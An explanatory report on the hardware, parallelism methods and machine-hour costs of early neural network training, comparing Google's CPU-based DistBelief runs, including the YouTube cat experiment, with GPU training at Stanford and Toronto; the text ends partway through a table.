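# The cost of training neural networks on CPU clusters, and the move to GPUs

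## Neural network training and the machines it ran on around 2012

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set from examples in a computation called training. In the early 2010s researchers trained networks on either central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer, or graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw the images in video games. Google chose CPUs, and from 2011 its engineers built DistBelief, software that spread the training of a single network over hundreds or thousands of ordinary servers. Le, Ranzato and colleagues used it to train a network with 1 billion adjustable values on 1,000 machines for three days (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2012). A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues trained networks of that size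 at Stanford in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). The computer scientist Andrew Ng worked on both projects. GPU clusters then became the field's standard equipment.

Google used a thousand machines and Stanford used three, but the ratio of their costs could be very different from the ratio of machine counts. Each Stanford machine held four GPUs, while Google's relied on CPU cores alone. Comparing the costs requires knowing what training computes, what the machines contained, and how each group divided the work.

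### What training computes

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixel values and the last gives one number for each category.

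Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope,

new value = old value − η × slope,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Take a "network" with a single parameter w, whose output for an input x is w·x. There are four training examples, with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and correct answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the best value of w is 2. If the loss is the squared error, the slope for one example with answer y is 2x(wx − y). Start at w = 1 with η = 0.02, and take the examples two at a time, averaging the two slopes before each step:

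| Step | Inputs used | Average slope | w after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | −22.5 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | −2.25 | 1.595 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | −10.125 | 1.7975 |

Each pair of examples is a mini-batch. Steps 1 and 2 make one epoch, a complete pass over the training data, and steps 3 and 4 make a second. Averaging all four slopes before updating w would have taken the same arithmetic per epoch but allowed only one step, to w = 1.30.

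Strictly, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single randomly chosen example for each step, and textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treat the mini-batch version as a variant. The papers of 2012 use the name for both. A mini-batch takes more computation than a single example but gives a less noisy estimate of the best direction. Le and colleagues used mini-batches of 100 images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), from the University of Toronto, used mini-batches of 128 and made about 90 passes, or epochs, through 1.2 million images, which is about 9,400 steps per epoch and 840,000 in all.

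Each of those steps starts from the parameter values that the previous one produced, so a thousand machines cannot simply take 840 steps each in parallel. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012), the paper that describes DistBelief, gives this as the reason ordinary SGD was impractical for very large data sets.

Real networks get their slopes from an algorithm called backpropagation. A forward pass computes the output, with one multiplication and one addition for every connection between neurons. A backward pass then carries the error from the last layer towards the first. It uses each connection twice more, once to pass the error back and once to work out the slope for that connection's weight. Training therefore takes roughly six arithmetic operations per connection per example. *Project Adam* (Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues, 2014), which describes Microsoft's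 training system, notes that for a given design, total arithmetic grows with the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data.

### Cores, GPUs, servers and the network between them

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A gigaFLOP/s is a billion operations per second, and a teraFLOP/s is a trillion. A network with 100 million connections needs about 600 million FLOP for each training image, which would take 0.6 milliseconds on hardware that sustained one teraFLOP/s. Manufacturers quote peak rates, but real programs usually run slower.

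A CPU of the period had a handful of cores, each able to run a separate program. Much of a core's circuitry is devoted to running one sequence of varied instructions quickly. A GPU gives far more of its area to arithmetic, with hundreds or thousands of small units that apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because computing a layer amounts to repeating one multiply-and-add millions of times. Nvidia, which made the cards these groups used, calls the small units "CUDA cores", after its programming platform. Dean and colleagues plotted training time against the number of cores and put a GPU on the same axis, counted in CUDA cores, although a CUDA core is not equivalent to a CPU core.

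A server is a computer built to run in a rack with others, and a cluster is a set of servers joined by a network. Google's servers for the billion-parameter run had 16 CPU cores each. The Stanford servers each had two four-core CPUs and four GPUs, with 4 gigabytes of memory per GPU. Memory mattered as much as speed because a parameter usually takes four bytes, so a billion parameters would fill one GPU's memory and leave no room for gradients or the outputs of neurons. Dean and colleagues described limited memory as the main weakness of GPUs. Training sped up little when a network did not fit in GPU memory, so researchers often shrank their networks or data to fit.

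The machines in a cluster can be connected by Ethernet, which is ordinary and cheap, or by InfiniBand, which supercomputers use and which has shorter delays and more capacity. Coates and colleagues gave the example of 250 million parameters, which occupy 1 gigabyte. Copying the parameters to another machine over commodity Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds, whereas their GPU code computed a gradient in milliseconds per image. Their InfiniBand equipment had a maximum rate of 56 gigabits a second, at which the same copy would take about a seventh of a second.

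### Dividing one training run among machines

Model parallelism splits one neural network over several devices. For example, a network that processes photographs can be split over four machines, one for each quarter of the image. Each machine stores the neurons that respond to its quarter, along with their weights, and all four work on the same photographs at the same time. Most of the arithmetic uses values stored on the same machine, but neurons near the edge of a quarter also need values from the neighboring quarter, so the machines exchange those values at each layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

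With three such groups of four machines, each group can train on different photographs. Each group holds a complete copy of the network, called a replica, and computes its own gradients. The replicas have to pool their results, or they would become three different networks. In DistBelief, they did this through a parameter server, a further set of machines that holds the shared parameters, receives gradients and sends back updated values. Running several replicas on different examples is called data parallelism. The twelve machines in this example combine it with splitting each replica across four machines, as Google did.

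Model parallelism and data parallelism put different loads on the network between machines. With model parallelism, the machines exchange neuron outputs and error terms, which may be small in volume but hold up the computation if they arrive late. The volume depends on how the neurons are connected. In the arrangement that Dean and colleagues drew, a machine sends a neuron's output only to other machines that hold neurons connected to that neuron, and only once to each. If every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer, the machines would have to send every output. Data parallelism moves whole sets of parameters and gradients, which is far more data per exchange, though the exchanges can be less frequent. It also doesn't help when a neural network is too big for one machine's memory.

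In synchronous training, all replicas must finish computing their gradients before the next update, so one slow machine delays the rest. In asynchronous training, replicas don't wait for each other, so they compute some gradients from parameter values that other replicas have already changed. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was little theory to show this was safe for neural networks, but found that it worked remarkably well in practice.

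### Shared and unshared weights

Parameter counts are a poor way to compare Google's image networks with the Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, because the networks use weights differently. In both, a neuron in the early layers receives input from only a small window of the image. AlexNet is convolutional, meaning that neurons at different positions use the same weights, so weights that detect an edge in one corner detect it everywhere. Google's networks are locally connected with unshared weights, so each position has its own, which increases the parameter count. Le and colleagues chose unshared weights because these let a network learn to tolerate changes other than a shift in position, and because they thought the arrangement was closer to biology. The Stanford group copied the design.

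Le and colleagues used colour images of 200 by 200 pixels and windows of 18 by 18. A filter is one pattern of weights over a window, so each filter has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights. If the window moves one pixel at a time, it has 183 × 183 = 33,489 positions. For one filter, a convolutional layer uses the same 972 weights at every position, while a locally connected layer stores a separate set for each position, about 32.6 million weights in total. Both need about 32.6 million multiplications per image in the forward pass.

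Unshared weights multiply the parameters without adding arithmetic per image, but they take up memory and, with data parallelism, add to the traffic with the parameter server. Google's network had 1 billion parameters, about seventeen times AlexNet's 60 million, but it did not necessarily need seventeen times as much arithmetic per image. None of AlexNet's convolutional layers holds more than 1% of its parameters.

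Later evidence suggests that the extra parameters did little to improve accuracy in general image recognition. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) reports that locally connected layers do worse than convolutional ones in practice because they overfit, matching the training images too closely and doing less well on new ones. Unshared weights were useful where position carries information. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) used several locally connected layers to recognise faces that software had already aligned.

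### Two data sets called ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web, sorted by the noun categories of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the full collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Some papers round the number of categories to 21,000 and others to 22,000, and papers from 2012 put the number of images between 14 and 16 million. This report uses the name ImageNet-22k for all of these. ImageNet-1k is the subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, used for an annual contest that began in 2010. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on ImageNet-1k.

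The smaller set is the easier test because it has fewer categories, they don't overlap, and the organisers removed some that were too obscure. In ImageNet-22k the categories overlap, so a photograph of a chair may be labelled "chair" or "furniture", and a network that gives the other label counts as wrong. ImageNet-22k also has no official division into training and test images, so research groups made their own.

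Krizhevsky and colleagues' network put the wrong category first for 37.5% of test images in the 2010 ImageNet contest set. Nearly the same network, with one more layer, was wrong on 67.4% of images from a 2009 release of the full ImageNet collection, which had 10,184 categories. Part of the gap comes from the training data, because their split of the full collection left about 440 training images per category, compared with roughly 1,200 in the contest. The contest's usual score, top-5 error, is more lenient and counts an answer as wrong only if the correct category is missing from the network's five best guesses.

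Google's 15.8% accuracy on ImageNet-22k cannot be compared directly with Toronto's 62.5% on ImageNet-1k. A fairer comparison uses the 2009 release of ImageNet, on which Le and colleagues at Google reported 19.2% accuracy and Krizhevsky and colleagues at Toronto reported 32.6%. The two groups split the images differently, but both judged that the choice of split changed results very little.

### The runs

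Most of the published figures on cost come from four groups:

- 2012, Google: Le and colleagues and Dean and colleagues trained locally connected image networks with DistBelief on CPU servers.
- 2012, University of Toronto: Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, for ImageNet-1k on two GPUs.
- 2013, Stanford University: Coates and colleagues trained networks modelled on Google's on GPU servers joined by InfiniBand.
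- 2014, Microsoft: Chilimbi and colleagues trained a network for ImageNet-22k with Project Adam, a system of CPU servers.

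## How many machines DistBelief used, and for what

### Why Google trained on CPUs

Google ran DistBelief on CPUs partly because it already owned so many. Jeff Dean, the Google engineer who led the project with Ng, said in Sequoia Capital's recorded interview *LIVE* (2025) that the team used 16,000 CPU cores "because that's what we had in our data centers". Dean's 1990 undergraduate thesis had compared model parallelism and data parallelism on a computer with 32 processors, too few to train a practical network. He told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that he revived both ideas when he started work on neural networks at Google in late 2011.

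The technical reason that Dean and colleagues gave in 2012 was the limited memory of GPUs, typically less than 6 gigabytes per card. When a network doesn't fit, the program has to keep copying data from the server's main memory to the card, and the arithmetic units wait for the copies. The largest network in their paper had 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 bytes each, that makes

1,700,000,000 × 4 bytes = 6.8 gigabytes,

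which is more than the card could hold before training had even begun. The gradient has one value per parameter and takes another 6.8 gigabytes. Adagrad, the learning-rate method described below, stores one more value per parameter, so the total comes to 20.4 gigabytes.

Google also used DistBelief to train a speech recognition network that would fit easily in a GPU's memory. Its 42 million parameters occupy 168 megabytes. Dean and colleagues justified using a cluster for this network on the basis of speed, since a large enough cluster reached the same accuracy in under a tenth of the time a GPU took.

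The memory limit also matters only if the network has to fit on one GPU. Splitting 6.8 gigabytes over four cards puts 1.7 gigabytes on each, and DistBelief already split networks over servers. Dean and colleagues mentioned a "farm of GPUs" only as a way to train many small networks and average their predictions. The Stanford group split single large networks over GPUs a year later. So the memory limit explains why Google wanted more than one device, but Dean's recollection about the data centres probably better explains why those devices were CPU servers.

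Google used hundreds of servers because a single server was too slow, not because it lacked the memory. Dean and colleagues measured speedups against the time a single server took, even for the 1.7-billion-parameter network, so one server could evidently run it.

Google had to write new software for the job. The team considered MapReduce, Google's existing tool for processing large data sets in parallel, but judged it poorly suited to repeating the same steps many times. They also rejected GraphLab, a system for computations on graphs of any shape, because it would not take advantage of a neural network's regular layers.

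### How DistBelief trained a network

A researcher using DistBelief defined the computation for each neuron and the messages passed up the network in the forward pass and down it in the backward pass. For a large network, the researcher also chose how to partition it among machines. DistBelief automatically spread each machine's share of the work over its cores and moved data between machines. Dean and colleagues ran networks split into as many as 144 partitions.

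DistBelief also split the parameter server into pieces called shards. With ten shards, each one stored a tenth of the parameters and applied the updates to them. A machine in a replica only had to contact the shards that held the parameters for its own part of the network.

This division made the traffic manageable. Take a network of 1 billion parameters, or 4 gigabytes, split over 169 machines, as in the cat experiment. Each machine holds about 24 megabytes of parameters. Over ordinary Ethernet, at 8 seconds per gigabyte, fetching 24 megabytes takes about 0.2 seconds, whereas a single machine fetching all 4 gigabytes would need 32 seconds. (Google did not publish the speed of its network, so these times are only illustrative.)

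The team called its asynchronous version of SGD Downpour SGD. In the simplest form, each replica repeats this cycle on its own portion of the training data:

1. It fetches the current parameters from the parameter server.
2. It computes the gradient on one mini-batch.
3. It pushes the gradient to the parameter server.
4. Each shard applies its part of the gradient to the parameters it holds.

A replica can communicate less by fetching parameters only every few steps and adding up several gradients before pushing them. Between fetches, it updates its local copy of the parameters. Fetching, computing and pushing can also run at the same time in separate threads. In their published experiments, Dean and colleagues fetched and pushed at every step to keep the comparison with ordinary SGD simple.

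The one-parameter network w·x shows what can go wrong when replicas don't wait for each other. Its best value is w = 2, and training starts at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. Suppose replica A has inputs 1 and 2, replica B has inputs 3 and 4, and both fetch w = 1. A computes an average slope of −5 and B computes −25. A's gradient arrives first, and the server moves w to 1.10. B's gradient was computed for w = 1, but the server applies it anyway when it arrives, and w becomes 1.60. If B had waited for A's update, w would have become 1.55, so the stale gradient did little harm.

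With more replicas, the errors can add up. If four replicas all fetched w = 1 and all drew inputs 3 and 4, each would push a slope of −25. The server would apply all four, moving w to 3.0 when the right value is 2.

Besides being stale, the parameters a replica fetched might never have existed together. The shards ran independently, so at any moment some had applied more updates than others, or the same updates in a different order.

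Dean and colleagues found that Adagrad, a method from 2011 that they borrowed, made Downpour SGD much more stable. Adagrad gives every parameter its own learning rate, which shrinks as that parameter's gradients accumulate:

learning rate for parameter i at update K = γ / √(sum of the squares of parameter i's first K gradients),

where γ is a constant for the whole network. In the example with four replicas, the first push of −25 moves w by γ. The next three move it by 0.71γ, 0.58γ and 0.50γ, so a pile-up of identical stale gradients has less and less effect. Each shard can do this calculation alone, because it needs only the past gradients of the parameters it holds.

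The team combined Adagrad with a "warm start", in which a single replica trained alone, for about 10 hours in the speech experiments, before the others joined. Together the two measures allowed more replicas to work at once and, the team reported, almost entirely removed the instability. The team conjectured that Adagrad helped so much because it stabilizes the most volatile parameters and adjusts the learning rate to each layer, but they did not test this.

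Asynchronous training was also less disrupted by machine failures. In Downpour SGD, a failed machine stopped only its own replica, and the others kept training. The loss was still sizeable when a replica was large. In the cat experiment, one broken server could halt the other 168 in its replica, which held about a fifth of the computing machines.

DistBelief had a second training method, Sandblaster L-BFGS. L-BFGS is an older algorithm that uses the history of recent gradients to choose better steps, and it computes each gradient over a large batch of examples. In Sandblaster, a coordinator divides the batch into small portions and gives more of them to faster replicas. Near the end of the batch, it assigns the same portion to several replicas and uses the first result to arrive. The coordinator sends only short commands to the shards and never handles the parameters itself. Replicas fetch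 parameters once per batch, so Sandblaster needs less communication than Downpour SGD, and the team thought it might train faster with a very large number of cores, such as 30,000. They used Downpour SGD for the large image network.

Google kept using DistBelief for some years. Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* says the company used DistBelief to train GoogLeNet, its winning entry in the detection part of the 2014 ImageNet contest.

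### The machines in the cat experiment

The run that made DistBelief famous used no labels. Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. For an image x, each of its three stages had to make this quantity small:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The weights W₁ turn the image into features and the weights W₂ turn the features back into an image, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term sums the outputs of pooling neurons, each of which combines a small neighbourhood of features through fixed weights H. It favours features that activate few of these neurons. The constant λ, set to 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is a small constant.

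Many autoencoders use the same weights to encode and decode. Le and colleagues used separate weights, W₁ and W₂, because this gave better features and was easier to run in parallel. Sharing the weights would have roughly halved the number of parameters, so the network had a billion parameters partly because of the hardware it ran on.

Each replica ran on 169 machines with 16 cores apiece, and each of the five replicas trained on its own fifth of the images. The parameter server had 256 partitions. The reported total was 1,000 machines, or 16,000 cores, for three days. That is 72,000 machine-hours (1,000 machines × 72 hours), or 1,152,000 core-hours at 16 cores per machine.

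| | One replica | Five replicas | Whole cluster, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 169 | 845 | 1,000 |
| Cores | 2,704 | 13,520 | 16,000 |
| Machine-hours | 12,168 | 60,840 | 72,000 |
| Core-hours | 194,688 | 973,440 | 1,152,000 |

The five replicas account for 845 machines, which leaves 155 for the 256 partitions of the parameter server. Some machines may have held more than one partition, the parameter server may have shared machines with the replicas, or 1,000 may be a rounded figure. The uncertainty is around 15%, which is small compared with the ratio of 1,000 machines to three.

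The training time is slightly uncertain. The research paper gives three days, but Dean and Ng (2012), announcing the result in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, asked what a simulated "newborn brain" would learn from watching YouTube for a week. A week on 1,000 machines would be 168,000 machine-hours. The research paper's figure is the better one, because Dean and Ng put their question informally.

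### Sixteen thousand cores, not computers

Many accounts of the experiment say it used 16,000 computers, which is too high by a factor of 16. The error seems to come from the headline of the *New York Times* article that first reported the experiment, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012). The article's text refers to 16,000 "computer processors", which is also imprecise because a processor chip usually contains several cores. A day later, Dean and Ng correctly gave the figure as 16,000 CPU cores.

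Other publications still repeated the headline figure. Microsoft's *On Welsh Corgis, Computer Vision, and the Power of Deep Learning*, which introduced a rival system, described Google's as a network of 16,000 computers. The same mistake appears in the title of History of Information's entry, *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity*. It greatly exaggerates the difference between Google's machine count and Stanford's, which was three GPU servers. Google used about 333 times as many machines as Stanford, but a count of 16,000 would make the ratio more than 5,300.

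R&D World (2013) made a less common error. It correctly reported about 1,000 servers and 16,000 cores, but gave the cat network 1.7 billion parameters, which is the size of the ImageNet network that Dean and colleagues described.

### What the run found

Le and colleagues tested whether any single neuron responded to faces, although the network had been trained without labels showing which images contained them. They assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the neuron's output was above the threshold, and kept the highest accuracy. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly.

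Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, because 23,974 of the 37,000 images had no face. The neuron made about half as many errors as this baseline, but it was still far from a usable face detector.

There is an obvious worry about picking the best neuron and the best threshold on the same images that supply the score. With enough neurons to choose from, one of them will look good by luck. Le and colleagues ran the same search on an identical network with random, untrained weights, and its best neuron scored 67.0%. Luck in the selection was thus worth only about 2 percentage points. Their other comparisons are also informative:

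| What they tested on faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, untrained network | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron, trained without images of faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters cut from training images | 74.0% |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Best neuron, full network | 81.7% |

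In the most telling test, the team removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face, then trained again. Accuracy fell to about the level of a simple filter, which is good evidence that the neuron had learned from the faces in the videos and was not just responding to round shapes. The detector found a face in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches sampled from the original training images.

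Le and colleagues found the cat neuron by the same procedure. They had noticed that pets and body parts were common in the videos, so they built test sets for cat faces and human bodies and searched for neurons that responded to them. Ng said in a radio interview carried by WUOT (2012) that the team showed the network pictures with and without cats and "probed around" for a neuron that reacted only to the cats. Although the network learned without labels, the researchers needed labelled pictures to discover what it had learned. The best cat neuron scored about 75%, against 64.8% for guessing, while the best neurons for human bodies and faces scored about 77% and 81.7%.

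The paper's comparisons don't quite support the conclusion some readers drew from the experiment, that computing power was what machine learning had been missing. A Google employee argued in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from that month, that raw computation had become the field's main limit, and that the team had moved past earlier work "just by throwing more computation at the problem". But Le and colleagues also gave 1,000 machines and three days to more conventional autoencoders and to K-means, a simple method that sorts images into clusters. On faces, the autoencoders scored 72.3% with three layers and 70.9% with six, and K-means scored 72.5%. All three did worse than the best simple filter. Computing power may have been necessary for the result, but other methods achieved very little with the same amount of it. Ng was also cautious, telling Markoff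 he had a "gut feeling" that the field did not yet have the right algorithm.

### The ImageNet-22k run

The second large run had the more conventional goal of naming the object in a photograph. Le and colleagues started with a network that had learned features from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images, a step known as pre-training. They added a classifier for each category on top, trained the classifiers, and then adjusted the whole network using ImageNet's labels. As a control, they trained the same design from random weights using only labelled images.

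| | 2009 release (about 10,000 categories) | ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google, random start | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google, pre-trained | 19.2% | 15.8% |

On ImageNet-22k, the team raised the record accuracy from 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative improvement of 70%. The network reached 13.6% without pre-training, so pre-training added 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points gained. Pre-training mattered more on the smaller 2009 release of ImageNet, where the network fell slightly short of the existing record when it started from random weights.

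Google's two papers describe this network differently. Le and colleagues described 1 billion parameters and images of 200 by 200 pixels. Dean and colleagues described 1.7 billion parameters and images of 100 by 100 pixels, reported an accuracy of "over 15%", and referred readers to the other paper for details. Google may have trained two networks with similar results, or one of the descriptions may be inexact.

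The machine count is harder to pin down. Chilimbi and colleagues, the Microsoft group behind Project Adam, wrote in 2014 that Google needed 2,000 machines for a week to reach 13.6%. They counted the YouTube pre-training, with its 1,000 machines for three days, separately. Taking their figure,

2,000 machines × 7 days × 24 hours = 336,000 machine-hours,

which is 4.7 times the cat run. If these servers also had 16 cores, it comes to about 5.4 million core-hours. Adding the pre-training would bring the 15.8% result to 408,000 machine-hours, assuming that the final training took as long from a pre-trained start as from a random one.

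Neither Google paper confirms the figure. Le and colleagues reported 1,000 machines and three days for the unsupervised run and for the rival methods, but neither they nor Dean and colleagues gave a machine count or duration for the ImageNet training. The Microsoft researchers may have got the number from a talk or from someone at Google. It is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from a group with a competing system.

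Chilimbi and colleagues said Project Adam used 30 times fewer machines than Google, comparing Google's 2,000 machines with the 62 in their own run. Their run lasted ten days, or 14,880 machine-hours, which made their advantage in machine-hours about 23 to 1. If Google's ImageNet training took 72,000 machine-hours, the same as the cat run, the advantage would shrink to less than 5 to 1. In either case, better software was not the only difference, because Microsoft trained a convolutional network.

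### What machine-hours leave out

Machine-hours measure how long machines were occupied, not how much work they did. Google's papers do not name the processor in its servers, and 16-core machines can differ greatly in clock speed and in how many operations each core completes per clock cycle, so 1.15 million core-hours cannot be converted into a definite amount of arithmetic. Chilimbi and colleagues gave more detail about their own servers, each of which had two Intel Xeon E5-2450L processors, with 16 cores in total running at 1.8 gigahertz, and 98 gigabytes of memory.

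The published counts also cover only the runs that researchers chose to report, and research takes many more. In the cat paper alone, Le and colleagues trained the main network, one without contrast normalisation, one without faces, two conventional autoencoders and a K-means model. They reported using 1,000 machines for three days for the main network and the rival methods. If each of the six took that long, the total was 432,000 machine-hours, six times the usual figure. They also trained versions with different window sizes and numbers of feature maps, and tried various settings for the rival methods. Abandoned runs and bugs would add to this, but no one has published a count of those for DistBelief. The final run's 72,000 machine-hours is a reasonable estimate for repeating the experiment once the method is known, but finding the method must have taken several times more.

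Groups also differ in which machines they count as part of a run. Microsoft's 62 machines comprised 48 for training, 10 for the parameter server and 4 that only prepared and delivered images. The count excludes the standby machines kept in the same 120-machine cluster in case of failure. Google did not specify whether its 1,000 machines included spares or the machines that stored the images.

The training machines were not computing all the time. Le and colleagues divided the cores of each server into three groups, one to read data, one to send it and one to do arithmetic, so some of the 16,000 cores did no training arithmetic. The machines in a replica also ran at different speeds, and many sat idle until the slowest had finished. Dean and colleagues named this as the usual reason that splitting a network across machines sped up training less than it should. For their largest networks, they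 reported efficient use of 32 machines per replica, with all 16 cores busy on each, but the replicas in the cat experiment were more than five times that size.

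## Speedup and efficiency on a CPU cluster

### Speedup, efficiency and machine time

A machine that sits waiting for another still adds to the machine-hours of a run. To find out how much a cluster loses this way, time the same job on one machine and on N machines. If T(N) is the time the job takes on N machines, then

speedup: S(N) = T(1) / T(N)

parallel efficiency: S(N) / N

machine time per unit of work, relative to one machine: N / S(N).

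The last formula holds because N machines working for T(N) hours use N × T(N) machine-hours, while a single machine uses T(1). For example, if a job takes 10 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on eight, the speedup is 4 and the efficiency is 50%. The eight machines use 20 machine-hours, twice as many as the single machine.

At a fixed price per machine-hour, running a job on N machines costs less than running it on one only if the speedup is greater than N. This can happen, for instance when the job doesn't fit in one machine's memory, but normally the cluster costs more and finishes sooner.

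These formulas describe what *Modeling Scalability of Distributed Machine Learning* (2016) calls strong scaling, where the machines divide a fixed amount of work. In weak scaling, the work grows with the cluster, and the aim is to keep the running time constant. Training with small mini-batches is a hard case of strong scaling because the machines have to divide the small amount of work in each step.

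### Faster steps, faster training, cheaper training

"Ten times faster" can mean that the cluster processes mini-batches ten times as fast, or that it reaches a given accuracy in a tenth of the time. Neither kind of speedup necessarily makes training cheaper.

Suppose one machine processes 1,000 mini-batches an hour and needs 100,000 to reach the target accuracy, which takes 100 hours. With asynchronous training, ten replicas together process 8,000 mini-batches an hour. But some of their gradients are stale, so they need 160,000 mini-batches to reach the same accuracy, which takes 20 hours.

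| | One machine | Ten replicas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches per hour | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times as fast |
| Hours to target accuracy | 100 | 20 | 5 times as fast |
| Machine-hours | 100 | 200 | twice the cost |

The penalty for stale gradients is real, although its size here is made up. Dean and Vinyals (2015) listed it as the main drawback of asynchronous training in their slides for a conference tutorial, *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks*. For dense networks, which use all their parameters on every example, they put the speedup from 50 replicas at 10 to 40 times, an efficiency of 20% to 80%.

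With model parallelism alone, the machines that share a single replica compute the same steps one machine would, so if each mini-batch takes a twelfth of the time, the whole training run does too. When several replicas train together, the time per mini-batch is no longer enough to determine how long training takes.

### DistBelief's measurements

Dean and colleagues measured model parallelism in this pure form. They took four networks, split a single replica of each over a growing number of machines, and recorded the average time to process one mini-batch. They gave exact figures for the smallest network, which recognised speech, and for the largest, which recognised images:

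| Network | Machines | Speedup | Parallel efficiency | Machine time, relative to one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 42 million parameters | 8 | 2.2 | 27.5% | 3.6 |
| Images, 1.7 billion parameters | 81 | just over 12 | 15% | 6.75 |

The speech network ran fastest on eight machines and slowed down when more were added. The image network kept getting faster with extra machines, but each added machine helped less. The other two networks had 80 million and 330 million parameters. In general, larger networks gained more from being split across machines.

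With 81 machines and a speedup of 12, each mini-batch took 6.75 times as much machine time as on one server. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post that explains the system, describes this efficiency as "pretty poor". DistBelief could use up to 20 cores on each machine, including the single server used as the baseline, so the speedup was in addition to any gain from using multiple cores.

The speedup of 12 is in time per mini-batch for the network that Google also trained on ImageNet-22k, and is not a result about ImageNet. The ImageNet result in the same paper, an accuracy of over 15%, is evidence for the value of a larger network. Dean and colleagues made a comparison with a GPU only for the speech network, so the paper has none for ImageNet, either in time to a given accuracy or in cost.

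### Why extra machines helped less and less

The usual cause is waiting for the slowest machine in a replica. The delay gets worse as the replica is split across more machines, because a larger group is more likely to contain a slow one. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of taking twice as long as usual in any phase. At least one machine will be slow in 7.7% of phases with 8 machines (1 − 0.99⁸) and in 56% with 81, where the average phase takes about one and a half times as long as it would without slow machines.

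Traffic between machines also limited the speech network's speedup. The network was fully connected, so every neuron needed the output of every neuron in the layer below. Each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had 2,560 neurons. If 8 machines divide each layer evenly, each machine computes 320 neurons. For one hidden layer and one example, it performs 320 × 2,560 = 819,200 multiplications and must first receive 2,240 values from the other seven machines. With 16 machines, each performs half as many multiplications but must receive 2,400 values. Every doubling of the machines halves the arithmetic each one does but slightly increases the data it has to wait for. For this network, going beyond about 8 machines added more waiting time than it saved in computing time.

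The image networks were locally connected and needed much less of this traffic, which is why they could use ten times as many machines.

This limit depends more on the network's connections than on the type of processor. Seide, Fu and colleagues calculated in *On Parallelizability of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Speech DNNs* that the best number of GPUs for a speech network of 46 million parameters, using model parallelism, was three in a single server. A faster processor finishes its share of the arithmetic sooner, so communication becomes the bottleneck with fewer devices.

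Amdahl's law is the standard formula for diminishing returns of this kind. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

and however many machines are added, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p). A speedup of 12 on 81 machines corresponds to p = 0.928. The ceiling would then be about 13.9, and doubling the cluster to 162 machines would raise the speedup only from 12 to 12.9.

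Amdahl's law assumes that communication takes no time, so the missing 7% does not represent code that could run on only one machine. *Distributed Training of Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) notes that almost all the work in SGD can run in parallel, and that the limit is communication that the software cannot overlap with computation. The speech network's results confirm this, because adding machines beyond the eighth slowed training. Under Amdahl's law, an extra machine may bring almost no benefit but can never slow the job down.

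CPU clusters could be more efficient than DistBelief. In *Distributed Deep Learning Using Synchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Das, Avancha and colleagues (2016) reported a speedup of 90 on 128 CPU servers, an efficiency of 70%. They worked at Intel, which makes CPUs, and they had several advantages over Google's team in 2012. Their network was convolutional, their servers belonged to a supercomputer with a very fast internal network, and their software sent gradients for one layer while still computing those for another. But they also reached a speedup of 14.2 on 16 rented servers joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet. Much of DistBelief's loss therefore probably came from its software and the networks it trained, rather than from the use of CPUs.

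### The speech network against a GPU

The speech network took in 11 overlapping snippets of sound, each 25 milliseconds long and described by 40 numbers. It assigned the middle snippet to one of 8,192 acoustic states, which are fragments of speech sounds. Google trained it on 1.1 billion examples. The network also fit on a single GPU, so Dean and colleagues could train it both there and on the CPU cluster and compare accuracy on test data hour by hour.

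| Method | Replicas | How fast it trained |
|---|---|---|
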